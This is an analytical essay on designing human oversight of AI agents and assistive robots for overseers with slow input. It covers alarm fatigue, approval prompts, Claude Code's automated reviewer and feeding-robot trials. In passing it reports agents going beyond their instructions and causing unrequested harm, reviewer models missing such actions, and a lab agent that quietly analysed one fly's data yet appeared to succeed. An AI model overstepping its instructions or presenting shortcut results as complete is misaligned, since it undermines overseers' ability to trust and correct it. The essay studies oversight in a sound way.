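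Even with 99.6% specificity, a detector that made one independent decision per second would trigger falsely about 14 times an hour. For exoskeletons controlled by brain signals, *Engineering Neural Interface Materials for Brain–Computer Interfaces* recommends evaluating false triggers and response time as well as decoding accuracy.

The right sensitivity depends on what the input does. An accidental approval may send a payment, whereas an accidental stop usually only wastes time. Under ISO's rules, the patient would need one input to reset the machine and another to restart it, which would take about 26 seconds at 13 seconds each. It therefore makes sense to require a longer gaze or a second confirmation for approvals and to let a single quick input stop the system. The Machinery Regulation similarly requires that a control with a hazardous effect respond only to a deliberate action and that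 an emergency stop be quickly accessible. However, if false stops happen many times an hour, the overseer may give up on the system or ask someone to disable the control.

### Error-related brain signals

When people see something go wrong, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response, called an error-related potential, within about half a second. Electrodes on the scalp can detect it. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the response is involuntary and does not interrupt the person's task. It could therefore serve as a veto that requires no movement.

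Detecting errors from brain signals is still unreliable. Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, reviewed 13 laboratory studies with average accuracies from 54%, based on only two participants, to 87.2%. One of the studies tested the signal as an emergency stop for a robot arm that crushed or dropped objects or moved unexpectedly, but it analysed the recordings afterwards and did not stop the robot live. In *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials*, software analysed the brain signals of 15 people as they controlled a robot arm and watched for errors. It detected 70.0% of errors and raised no false alarm in 86.8% of trials without one.

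At those rates, false alarms make up a larger share of stops when errors are rare. In most of the reviewed studies, the robot made mistakes in 20% to 35% of trials. If 5 of an agent's 100 actions are faulty, a detector that catches 70.0% of faulty actions and leaves 86.8% of correct ones alone would catch 3.5 faults and raise about 12.5 false alarms, so nearly four in five stops would be mistaken.

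The signal is more useful for deciding when to ask. Here, an alarm raises the chance that an action is faulty from 5% to 22%, and no alarm lowers it to 1.8%. The deferral threshold for an overseer who needs ten seconds per input was 4.3%. Without the signal, every action's 5% chance of being faulty exceeds that threshold, so the agent would ask about all 100. With the signal, it would ask only about the 16 that raise an alarm. Using the same losses per request and error as before, the total loss would fall from about 1,130 seconds to 640, although an average of 1.5 faulty actions would go ahead without a request.

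This leaves out the time needed to put on the electrodes, and it assumes that the overseer is already watching and can recognise the error. The response also comes only after the person has seen the mistake, which is too late for a payment unless the agent shows a preview. Nor does the signal make it safe for a robot to move faster. Three errors in ten would go undetected, so the speed limit still has to depend on the manual stop.

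The overseers who could benefit most may produce the weakest signals. Achanccaray and colleagues report that heavy mental workload and boredom both reduced the response, so it may be weaker in a busy nurse or someone who has watched a robot for hours. *Feel Your Reach* describes a live test with eight people with spinal cord injury and eight without. The system needed no calibration for each person, but the injured group's responses were weaker on average and varied more. Usama, Niazi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Trial Classification of Error-Related Potentials in People with Motor Disabilities*, recorded 43 people with cerebral palsy, stroke or an amputation, but they also analysed the signals afterwards rather than live.

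A robot can also use people's reactions to detect its errors. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025), a robot detected all of its errors in an assembly task and a packing task from people's speech and facial movements. It then asked whether everything was going well. One participant doubted that the robot could fix an error and had not planned to report it, but did so when asked, and the robot corrected itself. Asking is a sensible response to an uncertain signal because a false alarm does not halt the work. But reading faces would probably fail for people whose illness has weakened their facial muscles.

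### What the AI Act requires, and from when

*Article 14* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires human oversight of high-risk systems to include a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate" and does not require that the overseer can reach the button without help.

*Article 16* partly fills that gap. It requires providers of high-risk systems to meet the accessibility requirements of two EU directives, one covering public-sector websites and apps and the other, the European Accessibility Act, covering certain consumer products and services. In *EU AI Act*, the law firm Hogan Lovells calls accessibility a little-noticed requirement and treats poor accessibility as a potential safety risk. This makes sense for stop controls, since an overseer who cannot press the button in time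 has no effective way to interrupt the system.

Neither article applies yet. Under an amending regulation signed in July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

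The amendment also treats machinery separately. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must add rules for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, which must reflect the AI Act's requirements on human oversight, including the stop control. The rules need not reflect Article 16, which contains the Act's accessibility duty. A household robot that counts as machinery could therefore need a stop button without having to meet that duty, unless the Commission adds one. If the same robot counted as a medical device, both duties could apply. A personal software agent might not be high-risk, in which case neither the oversight duty nor the accessibility duty would require its maker to provide a stop that the patient can use.

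## Records from deployed systems: alarms, remote assistance and AI agents

Overseers seldom need to use a stop control, and the warning to use it may arrive among hundreds of other signals. Hospital monitors have produced large numbers of signals for decades, and AI agents now do too. Logs from both record how people respond when signals are frequent and most need no action.

### Alarms in intensive care

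For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The 77 beds produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems and found that 88.8% were false. This figure does not cover the other 2.5 million alarms, and the rate differed greatly among the six types. *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise* reports that 68.7% of alarms for ventricular fibrillation were true, compared with only 3.3% of those for an abnormally slow ventricular rhythm.

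Even a true alarm may need no response. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes that ended too soon to warrant treatment. Researchers therefore distinguish false alarms from non-actionable ones. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, call an alarm actionable if staff respond with an intervention that counteracts the patient's decline. They cite earlier studies in which fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms were actionable. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* reports that 72% to 99% of alarms were non-actionable in earlier studies, and up to 94% in more recent reviews.

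*Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* (Tronstad, Flaws and colleagues, 2023) reports 600,452 monitor alarms in one month in an Australian unit, or one every 88 seconds for each occupied bed. Staff acted on 5% of them. If a nurse took 30 seconds to deal with each alarm, the alarms from one bed would take 20 minutes of every hour, or ten minutes for each alarm that staff acted on.

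By the ask-or-act rule, a 30-second check with a 5% chance of being useful is worthwhile if catching the problem is worth more than ten minutes of the nurse's time, as it surely is when a patient is getting worse. Each alarm can pass that test even though there are far too many in total, because the rule treats *h*, the chance that the overseer catches a problem, as fixed. In practice, frequent alarms make people respond less, which is known as alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit recalled hearing.

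### How staff respond to more alarms

Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, measured how long staff took to confirm alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. The departments logged 396,011 alarms in two months, and the two larger ones had 17 or 18 alarms per nurse per hour. Staff typically confirmed the most severe alarms in 11 seconds and less severe ones in 132 seconds.

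Both delays grew with the number of alarms. The response to a severe alarm slowed by one second for every 128 extra alarms per hour, while the response to a less severe alarm slowed by one second for fewer than five extra. Technical alarms, such as those for a loose sensor, rose from about 100 per hour at five in the morning to 350 in the afternoon. By these estimates, the extra 250 would slow the response to severe alarms by two seconds and to less severe ones by 52 seconds. Staff seem to keep answering urgent alarms promptly and let the others wait. The link is only a correlation, though, and an hour with more alarms usually also has more patients, which could itself slow the response.

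These alarms take physical effort too. Staff have to confirm a severe alarm by hand at the bedside, though a less severe one stops by itself if the patient's readings return to normal. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* notes that the mental and physical effort of handling alarms can lead nurses to postpone or neglect other essential care. It is also not always clear who should respond. Staff told Johansson and colleagues that the whole team shared responsibility, and one physician said that an alarm could keep beeping because everyone assumed it was someone else's problem. If a patient and a carer both receive an agent's requests, each could easily assume the other will respond.

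Training nurses seems to help only a little. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and 46.9% afterwards. In the other cases they silenced the alarm without investigating, switched it off, ignored it or responded late. Reducing the number of alarms looks more promising. Johansson and colleagues cite studies in which better-adjusted limits and better skin preparation under the electrodes cut heart-related alarms by 9% to 50%. Drew and colleagues also recommend adjustable delays, so that a briefly abnormal reading does not set off an alarm. Postponing the alarm for a limited time works here because many of the problems go away by themselves.

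### How many machines one operator can support

A remote operator may get requests from several machines at once. Suppose each of *n* machines needs help *r* times per hour and each answer takes *s* seconds. The operator is then busy for a fraction

*ρ* = *nrs*/3600

of the time. If requests arrive at random and the time per answer varies widely, a machine waits an average of *sρ*/(1 − *ρ*) seconds before the operator turns to it. Waits therefore become long well before the operator is busy all the time.

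In the trial of the exploring robot, the robot with learned alerts asked for help 10.7 times in ten minutes and was moving again 11 seconds after each alert. If those 11 seconds approximate the operator's time, two robots would keep the operator busy 39% of the time, three 59% and four 78%, with average waits of 7, 16 and 40 seconds. These waits are somewhat overestimated, because a robot that is waiting for help does not send more requests. The simpler threshold alerts were more frequent and took longer to resolve, so two robots would already take up 79% of the operator's time. Better alerts therefore roughly double the number of robots one person can support.

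An operator who needs 30 seconds per answer would be busy 54% of the time with one robot, and two robots would take 108% of the operator's time. Slow answers therefore limit how many machines a person can supervise, even if every decision is sound.

The same calculation applies to drones and driverless cars. A company's ratio of vehicles to remote assistants is a poor guide to the assistants' workload unless the company also reports how often the vehicles send requests and how long each takes to answer. Averages can also mislead, because requests may cluster. If a power cut turns off the traffic lights, much of a fleet could need help in the same few minutes.

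### Approving commands by habit

The largest set of records on approvals comes from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Until recently it asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading, because if 97% of commands were fine, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. People may also reject a safe plan because they would prefer a different approach. To find out whether people notice danger, someone has to show them a command they should reject.

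Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and at some point in each session the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever they answered. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic's figures imply the following overlap:

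| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 15% of the dangerous commands that the automated check caught, but only 5% of those it missed. Asking them to approve whatever the check had let through would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Human approval after an automated check therefore adds very little if the human approves by habit.

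Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These percentages are values of *h* in the ask-or-act rule. The medication example assumed an *h* of 90%, which gave a deferral threshold of 2.2%. The threshold rises to 12% when *h* is 17% and to 40% when *h* is 5%. Some of the drop in blocking may come from differences between testers, because people who click through prompts quickly also see more of them.

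If the prompts themselves cause the fall, each one has a drawback beyond the time it takes to answer. A drop of 12 percentage points over 50 prompts is about 0.24 points per prompt. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a dangerous action will come up later in the session and do harm equivalent to 6,000 seconds. Each earlier prompt then adds about 1.4 seconds to the expected loss, on top of the 2 seconds needed to answer it, so a system that counts only answering time will prompt too often.

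The testers had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than people working on their own projects. Anthropic also ran the study on its own product. Besides the test, it looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the flagged sessions that used the automated check.

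That comparison may be unfair to manual approval, because people choose it for riskier work. Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026), a promotional article published by Anthropic, describes an engineer who uses the automated check most of the time but verifies each action by hand when working on live systems, where a mistake does the most harm.

#### Switching the prompts off

Many users avoid the prompts by writing standing permissions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written one for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad in practice, such as letting the agent run any program in a common programming language. The share of users with a standing permission was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

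Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off, so the only alternative to an automated check in those sessions was no check.

### An automated reviewer

Anthropic's remedy, auto mode, became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps, so it now affects people who have never written software.

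Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how auto mode decides which actions to review. The agent can read and search files without review, and it can edit files in the project folder because the user can see and undo those changes later. Narrow standing permissions still apply, but auto mode sets aside very broad ones, which would let the riskiest commands skip review. A separate AI model checks everything else. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision.

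The check has two stages. A quick filter first decides whether to block an action, and it leans towards blocking. If it blocks the action, the model reviews it with more careful reasoning. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%.

The second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. The full check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, though with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat approval of one action as consent to a similar but more harmful one. Better detection of dangerous commands would not solve this problem, which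 is hard for any system that guesses at consent instead of asking for it.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. It returns to asking the user for approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, twenty mistaken blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions. A return to manual approval therefore usually means that the agent keeps trying risky actions or that the task requires them.

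Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The same reduction in interruptions would cut the time the gaze typist spent answering his helper robot's requests to open each door or drawer from 20 minutes a day to just over two.

The fallback suits him less well because, after hours without a request, he would have to approve every action, probably in the part of the task that is hardest to judge. A single question about the kind of action that was blocked, with an option to stop the task, would take less effort and give him more time to think.

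Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approvals do not keep people safe, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Anthropic says the check is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully, and recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Some of the customers in Vorwerck's article combine auto mode with manual review. One runs three or four sessions in parallel under auto mode but reviews comments on colleagues' code before the agent sends them. Another has set auto mode not to approve any message to another person.

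### Interrupting instead of approving

As people gain experience with an agent, they change how they supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined sessions from before auto mode became the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

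Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring, in which people let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but an agent that runs without approvals also has more chances to go wrong before anyone responds. The interruption rate does not measure how many problems people missed.

This way of working depends on being able to interrupt quickly. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds. The most common reason for an interruption, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical context or a correction, which usually means typing. The gaze typist in the laboratory would need longer than three typical turns to write a ten-word correction, so he would have to stop the agent with a single selection first and write while it waited.

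The agent's own questions also often need more than a yes or no. When Claude Code stopped by itself, it was asking for approval in only 11% of cases. In 35% it offered a choice between approaches, which a slow typist could answer with one selection. In 21% it needed diagnostic information or test results, and in 12% it needed passwords or other access, none of which an approval button can provide. The agent stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

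Anthropic also analysed nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. If that estimate is right, an agent that requested approval only before irreversible actions would do so for one action in 125. But Claude classified the actions, and nearly half of them were in software engineering, where changes are unusually easy to undo. The share could be much higher for an agent that sends messages, makes payments or moves objects.

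### Predicting when people will step in

If an agent could predict when its user was about to intervene, it could ask at that moment and otherwise continue. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) collected data for this purpose in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*. Twenty people each did 20 tasks, such as finding a flight or a used car, with an agent that operates a web browser. The resulting 400-task dataset, CowCorpus, records each action and whether the person or the agent took it.

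The participants fell into four groups: those who rarely intervened, those who stepped in late and finished the task themselves, those who took turns with the agent throughout, and those who made short corrections earlier and then handed control back. People intervened to correct mistakes, to state preferences they had not mentioned, and to deal with parts of a website that the agent could not handle, such as drop-down menus and captchas. These can also be hard to operate by gaze or switch, so the agent may leave people who rely on those controls with the work they most need help with.

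Guo and colleagues trained models to predict at each step whether the person would intervene. The best model was right at 85.3% of steps, the same as a rule that always predicts no intervention. The reported scores imply that the model caught 8 of the 37 interventions in the test data, where the rule would catch none, and raised 8 false alarms. An agent that relied on it would rarely interrupt people but would miss nearly four in five of the moments when they wanted to step in.

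The researchers nevertheless built a related model into a working agent. Sixteen people tried it and rated it 36.8% higher on average than an earlier group had rated the version without the model. Four of the 16 had also been in the earlier group, and the comparison was not randomised. The ratings covered effort, control and speed, so they do not show whether people caught more errors.

Such a model can learn an overseer's reluctance to intervene, just as robots that learn when to ask for help can. Guo and colleagues left out the group that hardly ever intervened because there was nothing to predict, but that group could include people who find every intervention tiring.

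### Losing the ability to oversee

An automated reviewer leaves the overseer with a few difficult decisions and little practice at making them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this weakens the abilities needed for oversight ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They build on the work of the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as a machine does more, and so are less prepared when it fails.

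They also describe how the decline could reinforce itself. Developers often train AI systems on people's approvals. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that present their plans that way, and those plans are harder to check.

The evidence for lasting skill loss is still thin. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite, including a brain-recording study of essay writers, is about people who used AI for their own work, and some of it is programmers' own accounts. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers happened within one session, so it may have been tiredness or habit that a break could reverse. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than beginners do, which suggests that at least some people get better at stepping in. None of these records measures whether the same overseers become worse at finding errors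 over months.

Mitchell and colleagues expect the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow as they happen. This difference is a good reason to expect agents to be harder to oversee, but it does not show that overseers lose their skill.

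#### Remedies that need more input

Several of their proposed remedies would be hard on a slow overseer. They suggest that people record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, and that the system ask questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" at important moments. An office worker could type an answer in half a minute, but the gaze typist might need several minutes. He should therefore get such questions only before the most serious decisions, with a short list of answers to choose from.

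Other remedies need no extra input. A system can track whether someone's review times shrink while their approval rate stays the same, or whether they disagree with the agent less often as the day goes on. Mitchell and colleagues take the second idea from research by Ancker and colleagues (2017) on alert fatigue in software that advises clinicians. But a slow overseer spends much of the review time moving. If the patient takes 10 seconds to select a button and 3 to read, cutting the reading to one second shortens the total by only 15%, which ordinary variation could easily hide. The system would have to measure reading and selecting separately.

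The organisational remedies include regular breaks, rotation between tasks, shared shifts and a rule that the overseer should not benefit from the approval. A hospital could adopt all of these for the nurse, but the patient at home has no one to rotate with, and he is supposed to benefit from what his agent does.

### Correct answers by the wrong method

Passi and Singh object to approval prompts for a different reason in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society. They argue that an intervention is useful only if the overseer knows the system, can see what it is doing and can control it. In the agents they observed, developers had put most of their effort into buttons for intervening, perhaps because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than explaining clearly what an agent has done.

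Their fieldwork took place in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. Its results fell within the permitted range, and the researchers at first believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found that it had used data from only one fly, whose speed happened to be close to the group's average.

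An approval step at the end would not have caught this, because the answer was right. Reading the whole record is rarely practical either. Passi and Singh describe another system whose component agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read at 240 words per minute. The nurse does not have that much time between patients, even if answering afterwards is easy.

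A better view of the data can make checking much quicker. For a task about how flies walk, the lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. The two lines alternately rise and fall when a fly walks, so one look at the plot shows whether the agent is analysing the right thing. But if the agent shifted the data by a single video frame, the plot would still look plausible while every label was slightly wrong. A plot like this particularly suits overseers with slow input, because they need not enter anything until something looks wrong.

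The laboratory also compared brief and detailed instructions in a small test. The agent did slightly better with detailed instructions but used more computing. The researchers worried that detailed instructions would give away the solution and spoil their test. That doesn't matter to an overseer who only wants the task done, but the overseer may have to type the instructions by gaze. Detailed instructions are therefore most worthwhile for recurring tasks, because the overseer can write them once and reuse them, as with a standing permission.

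Passi and Singh observed one laboratory, where scientists had time to study the agent's records afterwards. They recommend that organisations give overseers time, training and the authority to stop an agent. These measures would help the nurse more than someone supervising an agent alone at home.

### What the logs leave out about physical effort

Most users of Claude Code can approve or reject a command with one keystroke. In the laboratory experiments with the stiffening handle, people became reluctant to give the answer that was harder to report. For Anthropic's testers, rejecting a command was no harder than approving it, yet 86% of them still approved a dangerous one. Making approval and rejection equally easy removes one source of bias, but these results suggest that people would still approve by habit.

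The records cannot show what happens when each answer takes real effort. Fifty answers take less than two minutes at 2 seconds each, and nearly 11 minutes at 13 seconds. If habit depends on the number of requests, an overseer who answers slowly would take longer to reach the point where attention fails. If it depends on the time and effort spent answering, they would reach that point after fewer requests. Effort might also make people think harder before they answer, or say yes to get it over with.

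The hospital logs involve physical work, but its effect can't be separated from that of urgency. Staff were fastest to confirm the alarms that required a trip to the bedside, presumably because those were also the most severe.

Developers of AI agents could fill this gap with small changes to what they record. They could log the input method, the time from the request to the person's first movement, the time from that movement to the final selection, and any answer the person began but abandoned. Developers could then compare how often people reject the same kind of action by keyboard, voice, switch and gaze. Because the input method can reveal a disability, users should be able to refuse to have it recorded.

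## Interviews and home use: how much control disabled users want

Researchers have to ask people which choices they want, because logs only record what people did with the choices a system gave them. Much of the best evidence from people with severe motor impairments is about robots that feed them. Eating is a good activity for studying how much control people want because a meal involves dozens of small decisions, and a wrong one can cause the robot to hit someone's face with a fork.

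### Choosing between levels of autonomy

In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues had ten people with mobility impairments try four versions of a feeding robot. In the low-autonomy version, the person chose how the fork should enter the fruit, at what angle it should approach the mouth, and when. Each of the other versions automated one of these three decisions. The researchers also made the robot err on purpose in some of the automated trials, and it recovered after one more attempt. Eight other people with impairments watched videos of an actor doing the same trials.

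Neither group significantly preferred one level of autonomy to another. People agreed that the low-autonomy version took more effort than a fully automatic robot they had tried earlier, but automating a single decision did not noticeably reduce the effort. Those who watched the videos tended to prefer low autonomy to automation that made errors, especially when the robot failed to pick up the food. With so few people, only a large difference would have been significant, so users may still have a preference. The comparison also favoured low autonomy, because the researchers had tuned the system so that any technique a person chose would work.

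On average, people said they would accept errors in about 30% of attempts to pick up food and 25% of attempts to bring it to the mouth. If people would rather be asked a question whenever the risk of error is above these rates, and an answer always prevents the error, then a failed pick-up bothers them about three times as much as a question, and an error near the mouth about four times as much. The accepted error rates are rough guesses about future meals from people who had seen only one planted error of each kind.

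The six people with the most severe impairments rated the robot as more useful than the other four did. The effect of autonomy on the ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups, so there is no sign that people with more severe impairments want a more autonomous robot. They may have found the robot more useful simply because they have fewer alternatives. One of them said the robot's limitations would not put them off, because it "totally beats going hungry". If designers set the error rate by what users will tolerate, the people who depend most on the robot could get the least reliable one.

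### Ten meals at home

In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues (2025) tested a similar robot outside the laboratory. They designed it with two men with quadriplegia, one of whom died before the first home trial. The other, Jonathan Ko, and five more people with motor impairments each ate a meal with it in a cafeteria, office or conference room. Ko then used it at home for ten meals over five days.

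Users controlled the robot through a web app on their own phone or tablet. They selected a point on a picture of the food, chose one of three outlines of the bite, and told the robot when to bring it. They could let the robot do some of these steps without waiting for their input. At any time they could pause it, go back, or steer the arm themselves. They had a separate emergency stop button within reach, and the robot stopped automatically if it met too much force or lost contact with its safety software for half a second.

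In the campus meals, a typical bite took between 1 minute and 2 minutes 26 seconds, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. Much of the difference between users arose because those who used their voice or a mouth joystick could not give commands while chewing or talking. Users dealt with 47 problems themselves, and researchers stepped in 24 times. Of the 47 problems, 22 came during one man's meal, when his phone kept showing full-screen pop-ups.

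At home, the lighting sometimes interfered with the software that located Ko's face, and he did not want the robot coming near his eyes on its own. He steered the fork to his mouth himself, which took many small movements. Then he changed the arm's resting position so that he could bring the fork to his mouth by turning a single joint with one button. When a camera damaged in transit made the fork miss the centre of the food, he paused the robot above the plate and did the rest himself. The robot picked up at least 80% of bites unaided in only five of the ten meals, but Ko still found it empowering. He said he would rather take three times as long than be frustrated by how someone fed him.

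He did not want control over everything. When the researchers discussed letting him define the obstacles around the robot, he told them to "totally automate that". He had hoped to eat while working, but he dictates his text and cannot do that while chewing.

A trial like this can show that something is possible and reveal problems and solutions that engineers hadn't thought of, but not how common they are. A failure that never happened in ten meals could still happen in up to a quarter of meals, at the 95% confidence level. Ko was also a co-author, and the researchers set up the robot and stayed for the meals. He said he would have eaten more slowly if nobody had been waiting. Longer trials are rare. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) notes that relatively few robots have been used repeatedly in people's homes.

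Interviews are better for finding needs than for measuring how common they are. If one user in five has a need and always mentions it, a set of six interviews has a 26% chance of missing it, while a set of 21 has less than a 1% chance.

### Relief or loss of say

One participant interviewed by Bhattacharjee and colleagues disliked going step by step and wanted to give a single command, then control only the robot's speed. *WAFFLE* (2025) describes a robot that needs no command. The user wears glasses that detect chewing and speech, and the robot brings the next bite when the user seems ready. Of the participants, 87% ranked it first overall. A version that required them to open their mouths as a signal was the least popular, partly because it disrupted conversation.

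*Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) analysed comments on this robot and on another that adapts to facial expressions. Many of the 43 participants felt in control although they had given no commands, but only two had motor impairments. One of those two said, "I'm in control of the meal". Feeling in control is also different from being able to intervene. When the glasses did not detect that one person was still chewing, that person had to keep watching the robot, so a robot that relies on such cues still needs a stop control.

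Other users see being asked fewer questions as a loss. In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026) asked six disabled people to imagine a robot that would help them in a restaurant. The participants wanted high-level control and felt that too much automation could be restrictive. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) cites an earlier study in which full autonomy took significantly less effort than manual control but left people less satisfied on average.

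Few researchers have interviewed people with motor impairments who supervise software agents. Recent research on AI and disability has mostly been on other questions. *Are We There Yet?* (2026) assesses agents for blind computer users, *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026) covers people with cognitive impairments and their carers, and *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) is about what people tell AI assistants about their disability.

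The closest evidence comes from *Morae* (2025), in which blind and low-vision people completed 40% of tasks with an agent and 25% with a screen reader alone. However, the agent often made choices for them that did not match their preferences, and they struggled to tell when or how it had finished a task. The patient with ALS can see his screen, but if his agent worked in the background, he too would be unable to veto choices he did not know about.

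The two sides disagree less than it seems, because people who want fewer questions mostly complain about routine steps, while those who object to automation mostly worry about choices that matter to them or that they cannot see or undo. Another participant in the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues preferred the robot to act alone until something went wrong, and then to ask. In *Voluntary Triggering of Shared-Autonomous Prosthetic Control via IMU-Based Motion Gestures* (2026), one person with a limb difference informally tried an automatic mode with an immediate override and preferred it to the three modes in the formal test. The remaining disagreement is about which steps are routine, which varies from person to person.

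### Equal effort or equal risk

A system that serves both fast and slow overseers could aim to require the same effort from each or leave each with the same risk. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions a day for an office worker and 20 for the patient, and each action has a 10% chance of being wrong. Answering a request takes the office worker 2 seconds and the patient 13. Both catch every error they are asked about. Repairing an error they weren't asked about takes 20 inputs, each taking as long as answering a request. The office worker gets 13 requests a day.

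| Overseer | Requests | Time answering | Errors that go ahead | Time repairing | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker | 13 | 26 s | 0.7 | 28 s | 54 s |
| Patient, equal effort | 2 | 26 s | 1.8 | 468 s | 494 s |
| Patient, equal risk | 13 | 169 s | 0.7 | 182 s | 351 s |
| Patient, equal risk, inputs twice as fast | 13 | 85 s | 0.7 | 91 s | 176 s |

If nobody else checks the actions, the agent can meet both standards only by asking neither person anything or by making the patient's answers as quick as the office worker's. Halving the patient's time per input removes more than half of the difference in answering time, but does not make the effort equal.

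Equal effort takes the most of the patient's time, because he has to repair the errors he was not asked about. Asking him about all 20 actions would take 260 seconds and leave nothing to repair. Equal effort is easier to defend when someone else repairs the errors or when they hardly matter. Equal risk is not quite equal either, since the same 0.7 errors take him more than six times as long to repair.

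### Who sets the balance

Someone has to decide how much effort a user should spend to avoid an error. In the simulation of the feeding robot that estimates its user's workload, a small change in the weight that sets this trade-off more than doubled the number of questions the robot asked.

The designer could set the level of control without any input from the user. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) proposes this kind of arrangement for software that writes medication instructions for people with disabilities. The system's owners adjust the thresholds for human review, while users comment on whether the text is easy to understand. The researchers have not yet tested it with users. Owners may also be tempted to choose thresholds that keep their reviewing costs down.

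A model of the average disabled user, even one based on data, may fit individual users poorly. In the study behind that feeding robot, individual ratings varied far more than the group averages differed. A person's preferences can also change. For *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who need help with eating, who said that how they wanted to control a robot could depend on their energy that day and on how their condition progressed. To use such a model, the robot would also need the information that the user is disabled, and one of the six diners did not want it to have that information.

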